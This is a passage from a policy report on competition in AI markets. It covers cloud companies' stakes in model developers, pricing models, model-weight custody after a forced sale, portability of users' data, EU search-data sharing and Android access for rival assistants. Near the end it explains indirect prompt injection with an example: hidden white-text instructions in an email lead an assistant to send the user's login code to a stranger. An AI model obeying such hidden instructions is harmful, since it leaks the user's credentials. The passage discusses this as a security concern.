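| Stake, 2026 | 27% | 14.6%, non-voting | 13.4%, non-voting |
| Committed cloud spending, FTC study | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Committed cloud spending, 2026 | A further $250 billion | At least $110 billion by 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 |

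The developers have also become less tied to a single provider. At the time of the study, OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI could now offer its products on any cloud, though they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a capped share of its revenue until 2030. Quartz reports that Amazon agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, whose $38 billion contract with AWS is set to grow by $100 billion. Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

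Cloud companies and model developers now depend on each other. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Anthropic made about 44% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026 through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. It warns in its prospectus that these companies can see its prices on their platforms, and that they may put their own needs, or those of rivals they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. A prospectus has to list what could go wrong, so the warning does not show that any provider has favored itself or a rival in this way.

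Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic show the problems a cap could face. Amazon holds loans to Anthropic that would raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all, and although a contractual 12% limit restricts conversion, Amazon can waive it. An authority would also have to allow years for a forced sale, because the two stakes were worth about $308 billion at the flotation price, nearly four times what Anthropic raised in the largest public offering on record. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) adds that the non-voting shares become voting shares once sold. Anthropic's founders would keep control through their special share, but the authority should still limit how much one buyer can acquire.

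### How a stake changes the incentive to foreclose

Owning a stake in a developer makes a cloud provider less likely to harm that developer and more likely to harm others. In the earlier foreclosure example, cutting off a developer cost the provider a $400 million contract and paid off only if more than 4 million customers, each worth $100 to the provider, moved to its own assistant. If the provider also owns 15% of the developer, it also loses 15% of the developer's $1.5 billion yearly margin, or $225 million, so more than 6.25 million customers would have to move.

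Suppose the provider considers cutting off a second developer of the same size, in which it has no stake. It expects 3 million customers to choose its own assistant and 8 million to choose the developer it partly owns. The 3 million would bring in $300 million, which does not cover the lost contract. The 8 million would add $120 million through the 15% stake. The total of $420 million would make the cut-off profitable.

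A cap on shareholdings therefore protects developers without a cloud partner but somewhat disadvantages those with one. An authority should find out which group the likely entrants are in and consider the investor's other stakes. Amazon's stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, make it less likely to harm either and give it a stronger reason to disadvantage a third developer.

### The argument that partnerships finance competition

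Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that partnerships between cloud companies and model developers increase competition and divide the work efficiently, with large technology companies supplying money and data centres and independent developers supplying new ideas. Developers usually work with several cloud companies, which limits the risk that any one of them can shut out rivals. Barnett objects that authorities are acting before anyone has shown significant harm, and cites Nokia and BlackBerry as supposedly unbeatable leaders that the iPhone and Android quickly displaced.

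Events since Barnett wrote partly support this view. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights without being ordered to, and OpenAI and Anthropic each buy computing from at least two of the large cloud providers. Neither developer could probably have grown fast enough to challenge Google's models without the cloud companies' money.

The financing argument is now weaker for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion before its flotation and still had $131 billion. About $41 billion had come from Amazon and Google. Because Anthropic can sell shares to the public, it needs a cloud partner's investment less than it did in 2023, although Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The next entrant will not have that access to investors, so a strict separation rule could protect today's leading independent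 developers from a well-funded newcomer.

Chip suppliers could replace some of the money that model developers get from cloud companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chip designer Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in loan notes instead of cash for the chips it leases to Anthropic. AI Now's proposed ban on investment by chip designers would have to cover loans to block this funding too. Google can make $30 billion of its own funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

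The US Justice Department faced this trade-off in its search case against Google. In November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for a fast-changing market, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Barnett objects that even the notice requirement went well beyond the normal rules for reporting mergers. Google has since invested about $30 billion more in Anthropic. A forced sale in 2025 would probably have prevented that investment, though other investors might have supplied part of the money.

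### The double mark-up

Separation can also raise prices. If a cloud company and a developer both have market power, each adds its own margin, whereas a single company that owned both would add only one.

Suppose demand for an AI assistant is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold. Each unit needs cloud computing that costs 20 to provide, and the developer has no other running costs. A company that owns both the cloud provider and the developer earns a profit of (P − 20) × (100 − P). Its profit is highest at a price of 60, halfway between 20 and 100, where it sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

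If the two businesses are separated, the developer pays the cloud company w per unit. The developer sets its own price halfway between w and 100, so it sells (100 − w) ÷ 2 units. The cloud company earns w − 20 on each unit, and its total profit is highest when w = 60. The developer then charges 80 and sells only 20 units. Customers pay more, and the two companies together earn 1,200 instead of 1,600.

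If two competing developers each choose how much to sell, customers pay (100 + 2w) ÷ 3, where w is the cloud price. When w is 40, they pay 60, the same as under common ownership.

| Arrangement | Cloud price | Price to customers | Units sold | Cloud company's profit | Developers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns both | None | 60 | 40 | 1,600 for the whole company | Included |
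| Separate cloud monopolist, one developer | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Separate cloud monopolist, two developers | 60 | 73 | 27 | 1,067 | 356 |
| Two developers, cloud price held at 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 800 |
| Two developers, cloud price held at cost | 20 | 47 | 53 | 0 | 1,422 |

A cloud monopolist that charges only by the unit would still charge 60 rather than 40, and customers would pay 73. Something else has to push the price down, such as a second cloud company or a price rule.

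Two-part pricing, in which the cloud company charges a fixed fee plus a low price per unit, avoids the extra margin without regulation. With one developer, the cloud company can charge 20 per unit, so the developer sets the price at 60 and earns 1,600 before paying the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both companies at least as well off as separate mark-ups would. With two developers, the cloud company would charge 40 per unit and a fee of up to 400 each, and customers would again pay 60. Separation therefore neither harms nor helps customers in this example. With two developers, customers gain only when the cloud price per unit falls below 40.

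Large developers' contracts already resemble two-part pricing. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing, so an extra hour costs it nothing until it reaches the minimum. Ramzanali's neutrality rules would ban discounts for committed spending and might rule out such contracts. Combining that ban with separation could bring back the price of 80. An authority that wants both should allow a published fixed fee with a low unit price, open to every developer, alongside an ordinary hourly price for small developers who cannot spread a fee over many customers.

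The example leaves out quality, investment and the possibility that an integrated company refuses to serve rivals. If separation allows several better assistants to enter, customers could gain even if they paid a somewhat higher price. Real cloud companies also compete with one another to some degree, which reduces the double mark-up.

### Who holds the weights after a separation

No form of separation gives a rival developer the weights of a frontier model. Separate accounts and caps on shareholdings do not change where the weights are held. Ending a cloud company's rights to its partner's technology and outputs would reduce the spread of capability. But ending exclusivity tends to add copies of the weights, since a developer free to use any cloud will probably host its models on several.

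A forced sale can increase the number of companies that hold a model's weights. Suppose Microsoft had to sell Azure, and its licence gave it copies of OpenAI's weights. Azure would need them to serve its cloud customers, and Microsoft would want them for Copilot. If both kept copies, three companies would hold the weights instead of two. If each had a 2% yearly chance of theft, the yearly risk of at least one theft would rise from about 4% to nearly 6%. The order should therefore let only one of the two keep the weights. Azure could hold them and sell Microsoft hosted access, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have to specify whether the licence moves with the business.

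Selling a model business is harder. If Google sold Gemini, the buyer would take the weights, but Google's search engine, phones and office software depend on them. A temporary contract for hosted access would keep these products working without leaving Google a copy. The parties would also have to account for earlier versions, backups, unreleased models and smaller models distilled from the originals. A practical order would proceed in four steps:

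1. The seller lists every copy and every person with access, and stops making new copies.
2. A public body checks the buyer's security and ownership before any weights move.
3. An independent inspector supervises the transfer and the destruction of the encryption keys for the old copies.
4. The seller remains liable for any copy it failed to declare.

Checking the buyer matters because the highest bidder may be another large cloud provider or a company under foreign state influence. Ramzanali suggests barring foreign companies from holding 25% of an American cloud company. An authority could apply a similar limit to the buyer of a frontier developer.

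The new company also loses its parent's security staff, guarded buildings and monitoring systems. If replacing them cost $200 million a year, the base-case entrant's fixed costs would rise from $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion and its break-even share from 15% to 17%. Making the new company pay from the start would weaken the competitor the remedy is meant to create. The seller could instead put three years of security costs, here $600 million, into a fund before the sale closes. An independent reviewer should set the amount, because the seller gains from understating it and the buyer from overstating it. After three years the new company would pay for its own security, and the authority would inspect it on the same terms as other frontier developers.

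## Portable user data and shared search data

An entrant can rent accelerators on fair terms from an independent cloud company and still lose to a leader that knows more about its customers. Data portability and data sharing both address that advantage. Portability, which users must request, makes it easier for them to switch once they have found a better product. Sharing gives rivals a dominant firm's records about millions of users, which helps them build a better product. Users do not request this sharing, so it depends on anonymisation.

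### What an assistant's user would take along

Somebody who has used an AI assistant for two years would want to move several things to another, and text is easier to move than the software around it.

| Item | What another assistant can receive | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The text of questions and answers | The old assistant's index for finding earlier chats |
| Saved memory | Short notes, such as "vegetarian" or "works in Lisbon" | The rules for when to use each note |
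| Files | The original documents | The links between files and projects |
| Custom instructions | The wording | The old model's way of interpreting it |
| Connections to email or calendar | Nothing | The permissions, which the user has to grant again |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their conversations. In March 2026 Anthropic and Google also added import tools to Claude and Gemini. The user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, which lists what it remembers, and then pastes that list into the new one. This does not require the old provider's cooperation, but the old assistant may leave things out of the list or invent them. Gemini also accepts an archive of old chats.

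Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format, and to have it sent directly to another provider where technically feasible. EU data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include records of how someone used a service, but not conclusions the company draws about them. A user's questions, files and instructions to an AI assistant therefore qualify. Notes the assistant writes about the user, such as "prefers short answers", may not, although the user should still be able to get a copy under the separate right of access. It is unclear whether the assistant's answers qualify.

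Article 6(9) of the DMA goes further. It requires gatekeepers to give users, and any company a user authorises, free, continuous and real-time access to the data the user provides or generates on a designated service. A rival assistant could use this right to read a consenting user's Google search history. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not designated services, so the duty does not cover conversations with them.

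Even a complete export may not make the new assistant behave like the old one. An assistant usually personalises its answers by giving the model saved notes and passages from earlier chats along with the user's question. The software that picks those notes and passages stays with the old provider. Many systems search old chats using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and one model generally cannot use another's embeddings. The new model may also interpret the same instruction differently, so "be brief" might produce two sentences from one assistant and two paragraphs from another.

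The volume of text is a further obstacle. A user who has 20 exchanges a day builds up 14,600 in two years. At 500 words each, that is 7.3 million words, or about 10 million tokens, far more than most models can read at once, so the new provider has to summarise the archive or build its own search index. At $1 per million tokens, reading the archive once costs $10, a tenth of the base-case entrant's yearly margin on a customer.

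A portability order should name every item in the table, because a general duty to hand over "data" would let a provider send the conversations and keep the notes. It should also require direct transfer between providers in a common format. An intruder who gets into an account could export years of private conversations, so the provider should confirm each request through a second channel, but the check should be easy for users to complete. The receiving assistant should treat imported text as information, not as commands, because an attacker could hide instructions in it.

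Portability can also help the leader, as Google's import tool for Gemini shows. An authority worried about a dominant assistant could impose the export duty only on providers above a certain size. Either way, unless people already want to leave their provider, portability does not raise the share of customers an entrant can reach. There is little public evidence on how many people have switched because of these tools.

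### Why Google's first offer went almost unused

Search data is useful because it records what people do after they search. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines describes searching for "grand prix", clicking on nothing, and then searching for "grand prix attack", a chess opening. He left a well-known chess site after 1.5 seconds and stayed on a Reddit page for 38 seconds. From many such searches, a search engine learns that some people who type "grand prix" are looking for the chess opening, and it learns which pages satisfy them.

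Article 6(11) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The gatekeeper must first anonymise users' personal data. Google began offering such data in March 2024. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, a marketing trade press account of the Commission's full decision, reports that only one company took a licence and that it bought only a small sample.

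The main reason was Google's method of anonymisation. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Most distinct queries are rare, so this rule and a second threshold removed 90–100% of distinct queries and 30–40% of total search volume. Rivals need help with unusual queries that they seldom see, rather than with "capital of switzerland", as Desfontaines points out. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), the search engine DuckDuckGo complained at a 2025 workshop that more than 99% of distinct queries were missing, and the Czech search engine Seznam estimated that only 2% of the unique data was useful.

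The remaining data was also expensive. A company with search revenue between €50 million and €500 million would have paid about €3.3 million for each quarter's full file, or €13 million a year. After two years of talks with Google, the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must comply. It adopted its decision on 16 July.

| | Google's offer from 2024 | The Commission's decision |
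|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries that the rarity rule removes | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Level of detail | Quarterly totals and averages | Individual searches, in daily batches |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as Google's own where feasible, but at least 7 days |
| Chatbots that search the web | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per 1,000 queries | Google's extra costs plus a capped return |
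| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |

### Who may receive the data and what it contains

Recipients of shared search data must run a search engine that averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. They must also have offered it for two years or, if founded less than two years ago, have raised more than €50 million. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* confirms that AI chatbots with search functions qualify. The Commission reasoned that the part of a chatbot that finds web pages works like any other search engine, since it crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks, and rejected Google's argument that chatbots are virtual assistants.

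For each search, Google must supply the query as the user typed it and as Google corrected it, with the language, device type and approximate location. It must also list the results shown and their positions, whether and in what order the user clicked them, and how long the user stayed before coming back. The dataset marks where advertisements appeared but leaves out their web addresses. It includes searches in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written search answers. The Commission considers Gemini, Google's chatbot, another way into Google Search but left its data for later talks.

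Google must anonymise the data in five steps:

1. It removes account names, IP addresses, exact times and other identifiers, so that nobody can easily connect one person's searches.
2. It splits each query into words and recognisable items such as names and telephone numbers, and deletes the record unless more than 50 signed-in users searched for each of them in the past 13 months.
3. It deletes unusually long queries, which for English means anything above a limit between 50 and 75 characters.
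4. It replaces the location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people and checks that at least 1,000 users there share the same language and device type. If they do not, it gives only the country, and if that group is also too small, it deletes the record.
5. It reconnects up to three successive queries where the user was plainly refining the same search.

The second step accounts for most of the gain in usefulness. Perhaps only one person has ever searched for "repair antique accordion ghent", so Google's old rule would delete the query. The new rule keeps it because many people have searched for each of the four words.

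### Price and checks on recipients

Google may charge for the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its own average cost of capital. Suppose preparing the dataset costs €10 million once and €4 million a year, and serving each recipient costs another €200,000 once and €100,000 a year. Five recipients would each pay €2.2 million at the start and €900,000 a year, before the return on capital.

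The formula can let Google collect more than its one-off costs. Google divides those costs by the number of search engines that have started an audit or proved eligible within six months of the decision, and later entrants pay the same share. In the example, if only two had come forward by then, each would pay €5 million towards the €10 million. If three more joined later, Google would collect €25 million in total. An authority that adopts the formula should recalculate the share as recipients join and refund the difference to the earlier ones.

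Google can charge more to recipients with EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, by adding a margin of up to the percentage its search business earns. Anthropic is worth far more than €75 billion, so a chatbot from a leading developer would probably not get the same price as a small search engine.

An independent auditor must examine a recipient before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year. The recipient has to keep the data in a separate, encrypted environment, log all access, and delete the data after 13 months. It may not combine the data with other records or try to identify anyone. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a foreign state that poses a serious security risk, and it can ask the Commission to exclude others on public security grounds.

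Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that public authorities should judge foreign control, not the company whose rivals are applying. It adds that the capital requirement shuts out technically excellent newcomers with little money. Cost-based pricing also leaves Google with almost nothing to gain from licensing, so delay is its best strategy, and the decision provides no temporary access while the parties argue over price. A public body could vet applicants instead, and access could begin at a provisional price that the parties correct later.

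Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), which also covers a decision on Android phones issued the same day as the data order. Google appealed on 29 September 2026 and, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), asked the EU's General Court to suspend the data order in the meantime.

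### The privacy dispute

Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Google's Oliver Bethell, who says that people search for "their most personal questions" and that sharing them without adequate safeguards would do irreversible harm. In May, a Google scientist told the Commission that the company's security team had re-identified users in under two hours from data treated with the method in the April draft. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan* found the claim plausible given the technical literature. In TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, a representative of Brave, a rival search provider, agreed that the draft failed to protect users, and the independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik raised similar concerns.

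The Commission answered that Google had searched for the worst cases with 10 to 15 engineers, large computing resources and none of the contractual controls. Google did not show that an attacker could find a chosen person or identify many people at once. The Commission's own experts tested whether an attacker could link searches made by the same person. In a group of 1,000, the attacker linked searches on a similar topic correctly as little as 10% of the time, and the result for unrelated searches was close to random guessing.

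Linking a person's unrelated searches is the greater danger. When AOL released search logs in 2006, reporters identified a woman by combining her searches for a landscaper, a surname and a local housing development. Google found an error in the experts' report, which gave a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in a group of 5,000 when the rate was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical mistake. It matters less than it seems because an attacker learns little new from very similar queries.

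Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid for technical advice, accepts that the method leaves some risk. Where Google's tests showed too much risk, the Commission changed the rules, for instance by raising the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000. But a query made entirely of common words can still be unique, according to Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the decision. "Divorce lawyer for headmaster" with the name of a village would pass the rarity test, and a neighbour might guess who typed it.

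The law is also in dispute. Under the Commission's reading, Google must hide the identity of the person who searched but may leave in the names of people they searched for, whom the GDPR still protects. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank critical of the DMA, argued in *The European Commission’s Search-Data Trust Fall* that the Commission's April draft was forcing Google to share queries while insisting that they were no longer personal data.

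The contracts make abuse less likely, but they cannot undo a leak. A cautious authority could begin with one country's data and expand the programme after the first audits. The Commission must evaluate the measures within two years, and it can reopen the decision earlier if independent tests reveal new risks.

### The American search judgment

In the United States, data sharing is part of a wider antitrust remedy. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. Google did this mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine, spending $26.3 billion in 2021. Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025.

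| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | No exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app | A ban on paying for default placement; compulsory choice screens |
| Data | Part of the search index, and data on how users interact with results | Advertising data |
| Search results | Google must supply results and text advertisements to qualified rivals, within limits | Unlimited use of Google's results |
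| Ownership | Nothing | A sale of Chrome; a conditional sale of Android |

The distribution terms also apply to generative AI. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini to get the Play app store, or stop them from offering a rival assistant alongside it. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts for both search and AI apps to one year. Google can still pay to be the default, because Mehta found that a ban on payments could badly hurt browser and phone companies that rely on them. He also thought the money flowing into AI companies put them in a better position to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in for decades.

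The index data is a one-off list of web pages Google knows about, with some of its information on each, such as a spam score. The interaction data is what Google uses to build two of its ranking systems. Recipients pay the marginal cost. They must meet security standards, pose no national security risk and show that they plan to invest and compete in search. AI companies can qualify. A technical committee helps set the privacy and security conditions. Rivals can also show Google's results for a limited and declining share of their queries while they build up their own search engines.

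The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search-Query Data-Sharing Remedy* favors the American remedy because it is narrower and follows from proven harm. The EU remedy gives rivals records every day, but no index or ready-made results. The American remedy lets a small search engine serve customers immediately, but the list of pages it provides starts going out of date on the day of delivery.

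The judgment lasts six years, though the appeals may change it. Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend its duties to share data and supply search results during the appeal. The Justice Department and most of the states that had sued with it appealed in February, seeking a stronger remedy. PPC Land reported in September 2026 that Google's appeal was still under way.

### Whether data is a barrier to entry

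The argument for sharing search data is based on Google's scale. PPC Land cites the American court's finding that users enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile phones. Google sees unusual queries often enough to learn from them, which improves its results and attracts more users. In its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute expects shared data to help rivals overcome this disadvantage.

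ChatGPT's growth suggests that a chatbot can attract users without Google's logs, since it had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU by August 2026 without any of them. The Commission replies that chatbots still need to find current web pages, and that Google's own chatbots do this better because of its search data. Many rivals buy search results from a larger company, and prices have risen. Microsoft closed its Bing search interfaces for developers in August 2025 and offered a replacement costing 40% to 483% more.

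Extra data may also matter less than users' habits. In a field experiment reported in 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third chose to keep it. The researchers estimated that giving Google's click and query data to Microsoft would change Bing's market share only modestly. Microsoft is already the second-largest search company, so a smaller engine might gain more from the data. The finding still suggests that even a rival with better results needs help reaching users, which the American judgment tries to provide and the EU's data decision does not.

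The entry condition shows how shared data could help an entrant. In the earlier example, an entrant with a product 80% as good as the leader's needed 29% of the market to break even. If shared data raised the product's quality to 90%, the entrant could charge $216 instead of $192, and its break-even share would fall to about 20%. The licence would cost it a few million euros a year, compared with fixed costs of $1.5 billion. Shared data would help much less if the product was worse because of its model's reasoning rather than its search results.

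Google's main economic objection is that rivals could copy the results of its algorithms without making the same investment. The seven-day delay, the five-year limit and the ban on systematically replicating Google's results are meant to prevent this. *Rolling with the Punches* raises a separate concern that the data might help large chatbots pull further ahead of small search engines. The extra margin for very large recipients only partly addresses this concern, since a few million euros is trivial to a leading AI developer.

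### What each remedy would teach a model

Search logs can improve how a chatbot finds and ranks web pages, but sharing them transfers little dangerous capability and none of a frontier model's weights or reasoning. The Commission prohibits recipients from using the data to train general-purpose models. An auditor can check compliance by examining which programs read the data and which models they produced, although the ban will be hard to enforce when a developer uses one language model for both searching and answering.

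The fields the Commission specified cover links, positions and users' actions. If a future order added the text of answers from Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, rivals would receive millions of outputs from a frontier model, which they could use for distillation. An order should exclude that text explicitly.

Portable conversations contain such outputs by design. One person's archive is too small to matter, but a company could buy many. If a developer bought archives from 10,000 users like the one with 14,600 exchanges, at $50 each, it would obtain 146 million exchanges for $500,000. Anthropic attributed about as many exchanges to Alibaba's campaign.

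These archives would be less useful for training a model than Alibaba's collection. They consist of everyday requests, which teach a model less than questions chosen for training, and much of a two-year archive comes from models that open-weight models have since matched. The recent answers are more sensitive, particularly in cybersecurity, where open-weight models take longer to catch up.

An authority can keep most of the benefit for users while making bulk collection harder. Users' notes, questions, files and instructions should move immediately, since they contain little of the old model's ability. The old model's answers could move too, if the new provider uses them only to serve that customer and does not train models on them. Any company that receives archives from more than a few thousand users should have to pass an audit like the one for search data. Providers should also be allowed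 to investigate accounts that appear to exist only to produce exports, as long as ordinary users can still leave without delay.

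## Opening phones and messaging apps to rival assistants

Shared search data can give a rival assistant better information, but customers still have to reach it, and most of them do so on a single phone. The company that controls the phone's operating system decides which assistants can answer spoken commands, read the screen and operate other apps. About 60% of European mobile users have an Android phone, and Google has kept many of these functions almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini. The owner of a popular messaging app can also limit rivals' access to customers. In January 2026 Meta finished removing every general-purpose assistant except its own from WhatsApp. The European Commission has intervened in both cases, under different laws.

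### Why an equally good assistant can lose

If a driver says "tell my sister when my flight lands", Gemini can detect its wake phrase with the screen off, find the booking in the data that apps keep on the phone, look up the arrival time and send the text through the messaging app. A rival assistant with an equally good model is normally an ordinary app, which Android isolates from other apps in a sandbox. The driver would have to pick up the phone to open it, and even then it could not search other apps' data or send the message itself. Some rivals can connect to a user's email account over the internet, but this does not provide voice activation or access to apps that offer no such connection.

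Under the entry condition, this can raise the share an entrant needs to break even. Suppose the base-case entrant's model matches the leader's, but its app can do only 70% of what customers want from an assistant. It could then charge at most $168 a year instead of $240. If its costs fell in proportion, its margin would be $70 and its break-even share would rise from 15% to 21%. But sending a message or setting an alarm takes little computing, so losing those tasks might save almost nothing. If costs stayed at $140, the margin would be $28 and the break-even share would be 54%.

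Google denies that rivals are at such a disadvantage. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, two of its security executives, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), write that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, and that phone makers already build in outside assistants they have vetted. ChatGPT's rapid growth in the EU is strong evidence that a chatbot can enter the market without deep access to Android. It is weaker evidence about assistants that carry out tasks, which are newer and depend far more on the operating system. Deals with phone makers help developers that manufacturers want as partners, but a newcomer with few users has little to offer them.

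### The eleven features

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to let other companies' products use the same operating-system features as their own, free of charge. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a specification decision that applies this duty to AI services on Android. The decision covers 11 features, which the Commission divides into four groups.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Restricted |
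|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| | Always-on wake phrase | Answer to its own spoken name, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' data | Search data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
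| Actions | Structured integration | Use functions that other apps publish, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Operate another app in a hidden window, as a person would | Yes |
| | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use the small AI models already on the phone | No |
| | Own on-device models | Install its own small model and share it with other apps | No |
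| | Background execution | Keep working when the user is doing something else | No |

In April the Commission had proposed 13 features. It seems to have merged two of them into others in the final list, since context-aware intelligence now includes proactive suggestions and structured integration includes Google's own apps, such as Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages.

An assistant can operate an app through structured integration or screen automation. With structured integration, the app's developer publishes a list of functions that the assistant calls. This is fast and reliable but works only if the developer takes part. With screen automation, the assistant looks at the app and taps its buttons, which is slower and more fragile but does not require the developer to build anything.

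Google could easily get around an order that covered only some of the groups. A rival assistant that could detect its spoken name but not send a message, for example, would be little better off than before. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, a commentary on the April draft, notes that opening every layer together makes it harder for Google to comply at one layer while blocking rivals at another.

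Google must provide all this for free on every manufacturer's Android phones. It may not limit access to the default assistant or put it behind settings that are hard to find or use. It must supply documentation, let developers test the features before release, and give them any new function of these 11 features when its own services get it. The Commission let Google decide how to build the connections.

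The decision does not regulate default settings, so a phone maker may still preinstall one assistant and sell that position to the highest bidder, although the American search judgment limits Google's default contracts to one year. An authority would need a separate rule to change which assistant people see first.

### Certification

Google may limit the five restricted features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Google itself or an independent certifier checks each applicant. The timetable has four dates:

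- By 1 February 2027 Google publishes draft terms for consultation.
- By 1 May 2027 it publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications, each of which needs an answer within four weeks.
- By 1 August 2027 all the features must work, except that phones need not yet listen for several assistants at once. Google has to include them in the next major version, Android 18.
- By 1 August 2028 phones must be able to listen for several wake phrases at once, so that a user can call different assistants for different tasks.

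The five restricted features are the ones that let an assistant understand a user's situation and act on it. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that certification returns to Google a power the Commission had previously refused to give a gatekeeper. In its March 2025 decision on connecting headphones, watches and other devices to Apple's iPhone, the Commission held that Apple could not choose who benefits from interoperability. It also held that a gatekeeper's trust in another company is subjective and unverifiable. The Android decision lets Google ask whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard to test, and whether it has advanced reasoning abilities. The reasoning condition could exclude a small firm whose assistant does one job well with a modest model.

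According to Wolters Kluwer, Google also approves the independent certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals and can suspend an assistant it believes is causing severe and immediate harm. Kleidermacher and Liderman, however, complain that certifiers could admit an app without any oversight by Google. Both descriptions would be accurate if Google approves the certifiers but does not review their individual decisions. The terms Google publishes in 2027 should show how much influence it has kept.

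Wolters Kluwer adds that outsiders will have a harder time checking Google's compliance. The April draft required Google to open specific APIs, which any developer can call and compare with the documentation. For several features, the final decision requires Google only to deliver a result. Google also has to publish fewer progress reports, so the Commission must find more problems for itself.

The EU could have taken decisions about access away from Google altogether. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a paper from a network of European free-market think tanks, proposes basic access for every app and deep access only for those certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A rival's access would then depend on public standards. However, most of the Act's requirements apply only from December 2027, after the Android deadline, and experts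 are still writing the standards for AI agents. Until they finish, certifiers will have to rely partly on their own judgment.

### The security case for a gate

An assistant that can operate other apps can also do harm in them. The best-known attack is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the assistant will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's emails, one of which contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to open the messaging app, copy the latest login code and send it to a stranger. A model that treats this text as a command could carry it out with the user's permissions. If the assistant were sandboxed and could not operate other apps, the same mistake would affect only the summary.

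Google objects that the July decision leaves ambient data outside certification, so an app that nobody has vetted could ask for continuous access to the microphone and screen. Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that Google must let users bypass certification and grant screen automation to any app, and they expect fraudsters to talk victims into using the bypass. The Commission replies that users choose which assistants get access, and that third parties face the same consent rules as Google. But consent gives little protection when a caller posing as the victim's bank persuades the victim to grant access.

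Apple (2026) raised similar objections to the draft, including the risk that voice activation would record people by accident. Apple might face the same demands next, and Google's warnings protect Gemini as well as Android's users. Several of the twelve outside experts who signed Google's statement work for testing and certification companies, which could gain business from stricter checks. The risk is still real, since prompt injection also affects Gemini and no developer has a complete defence.

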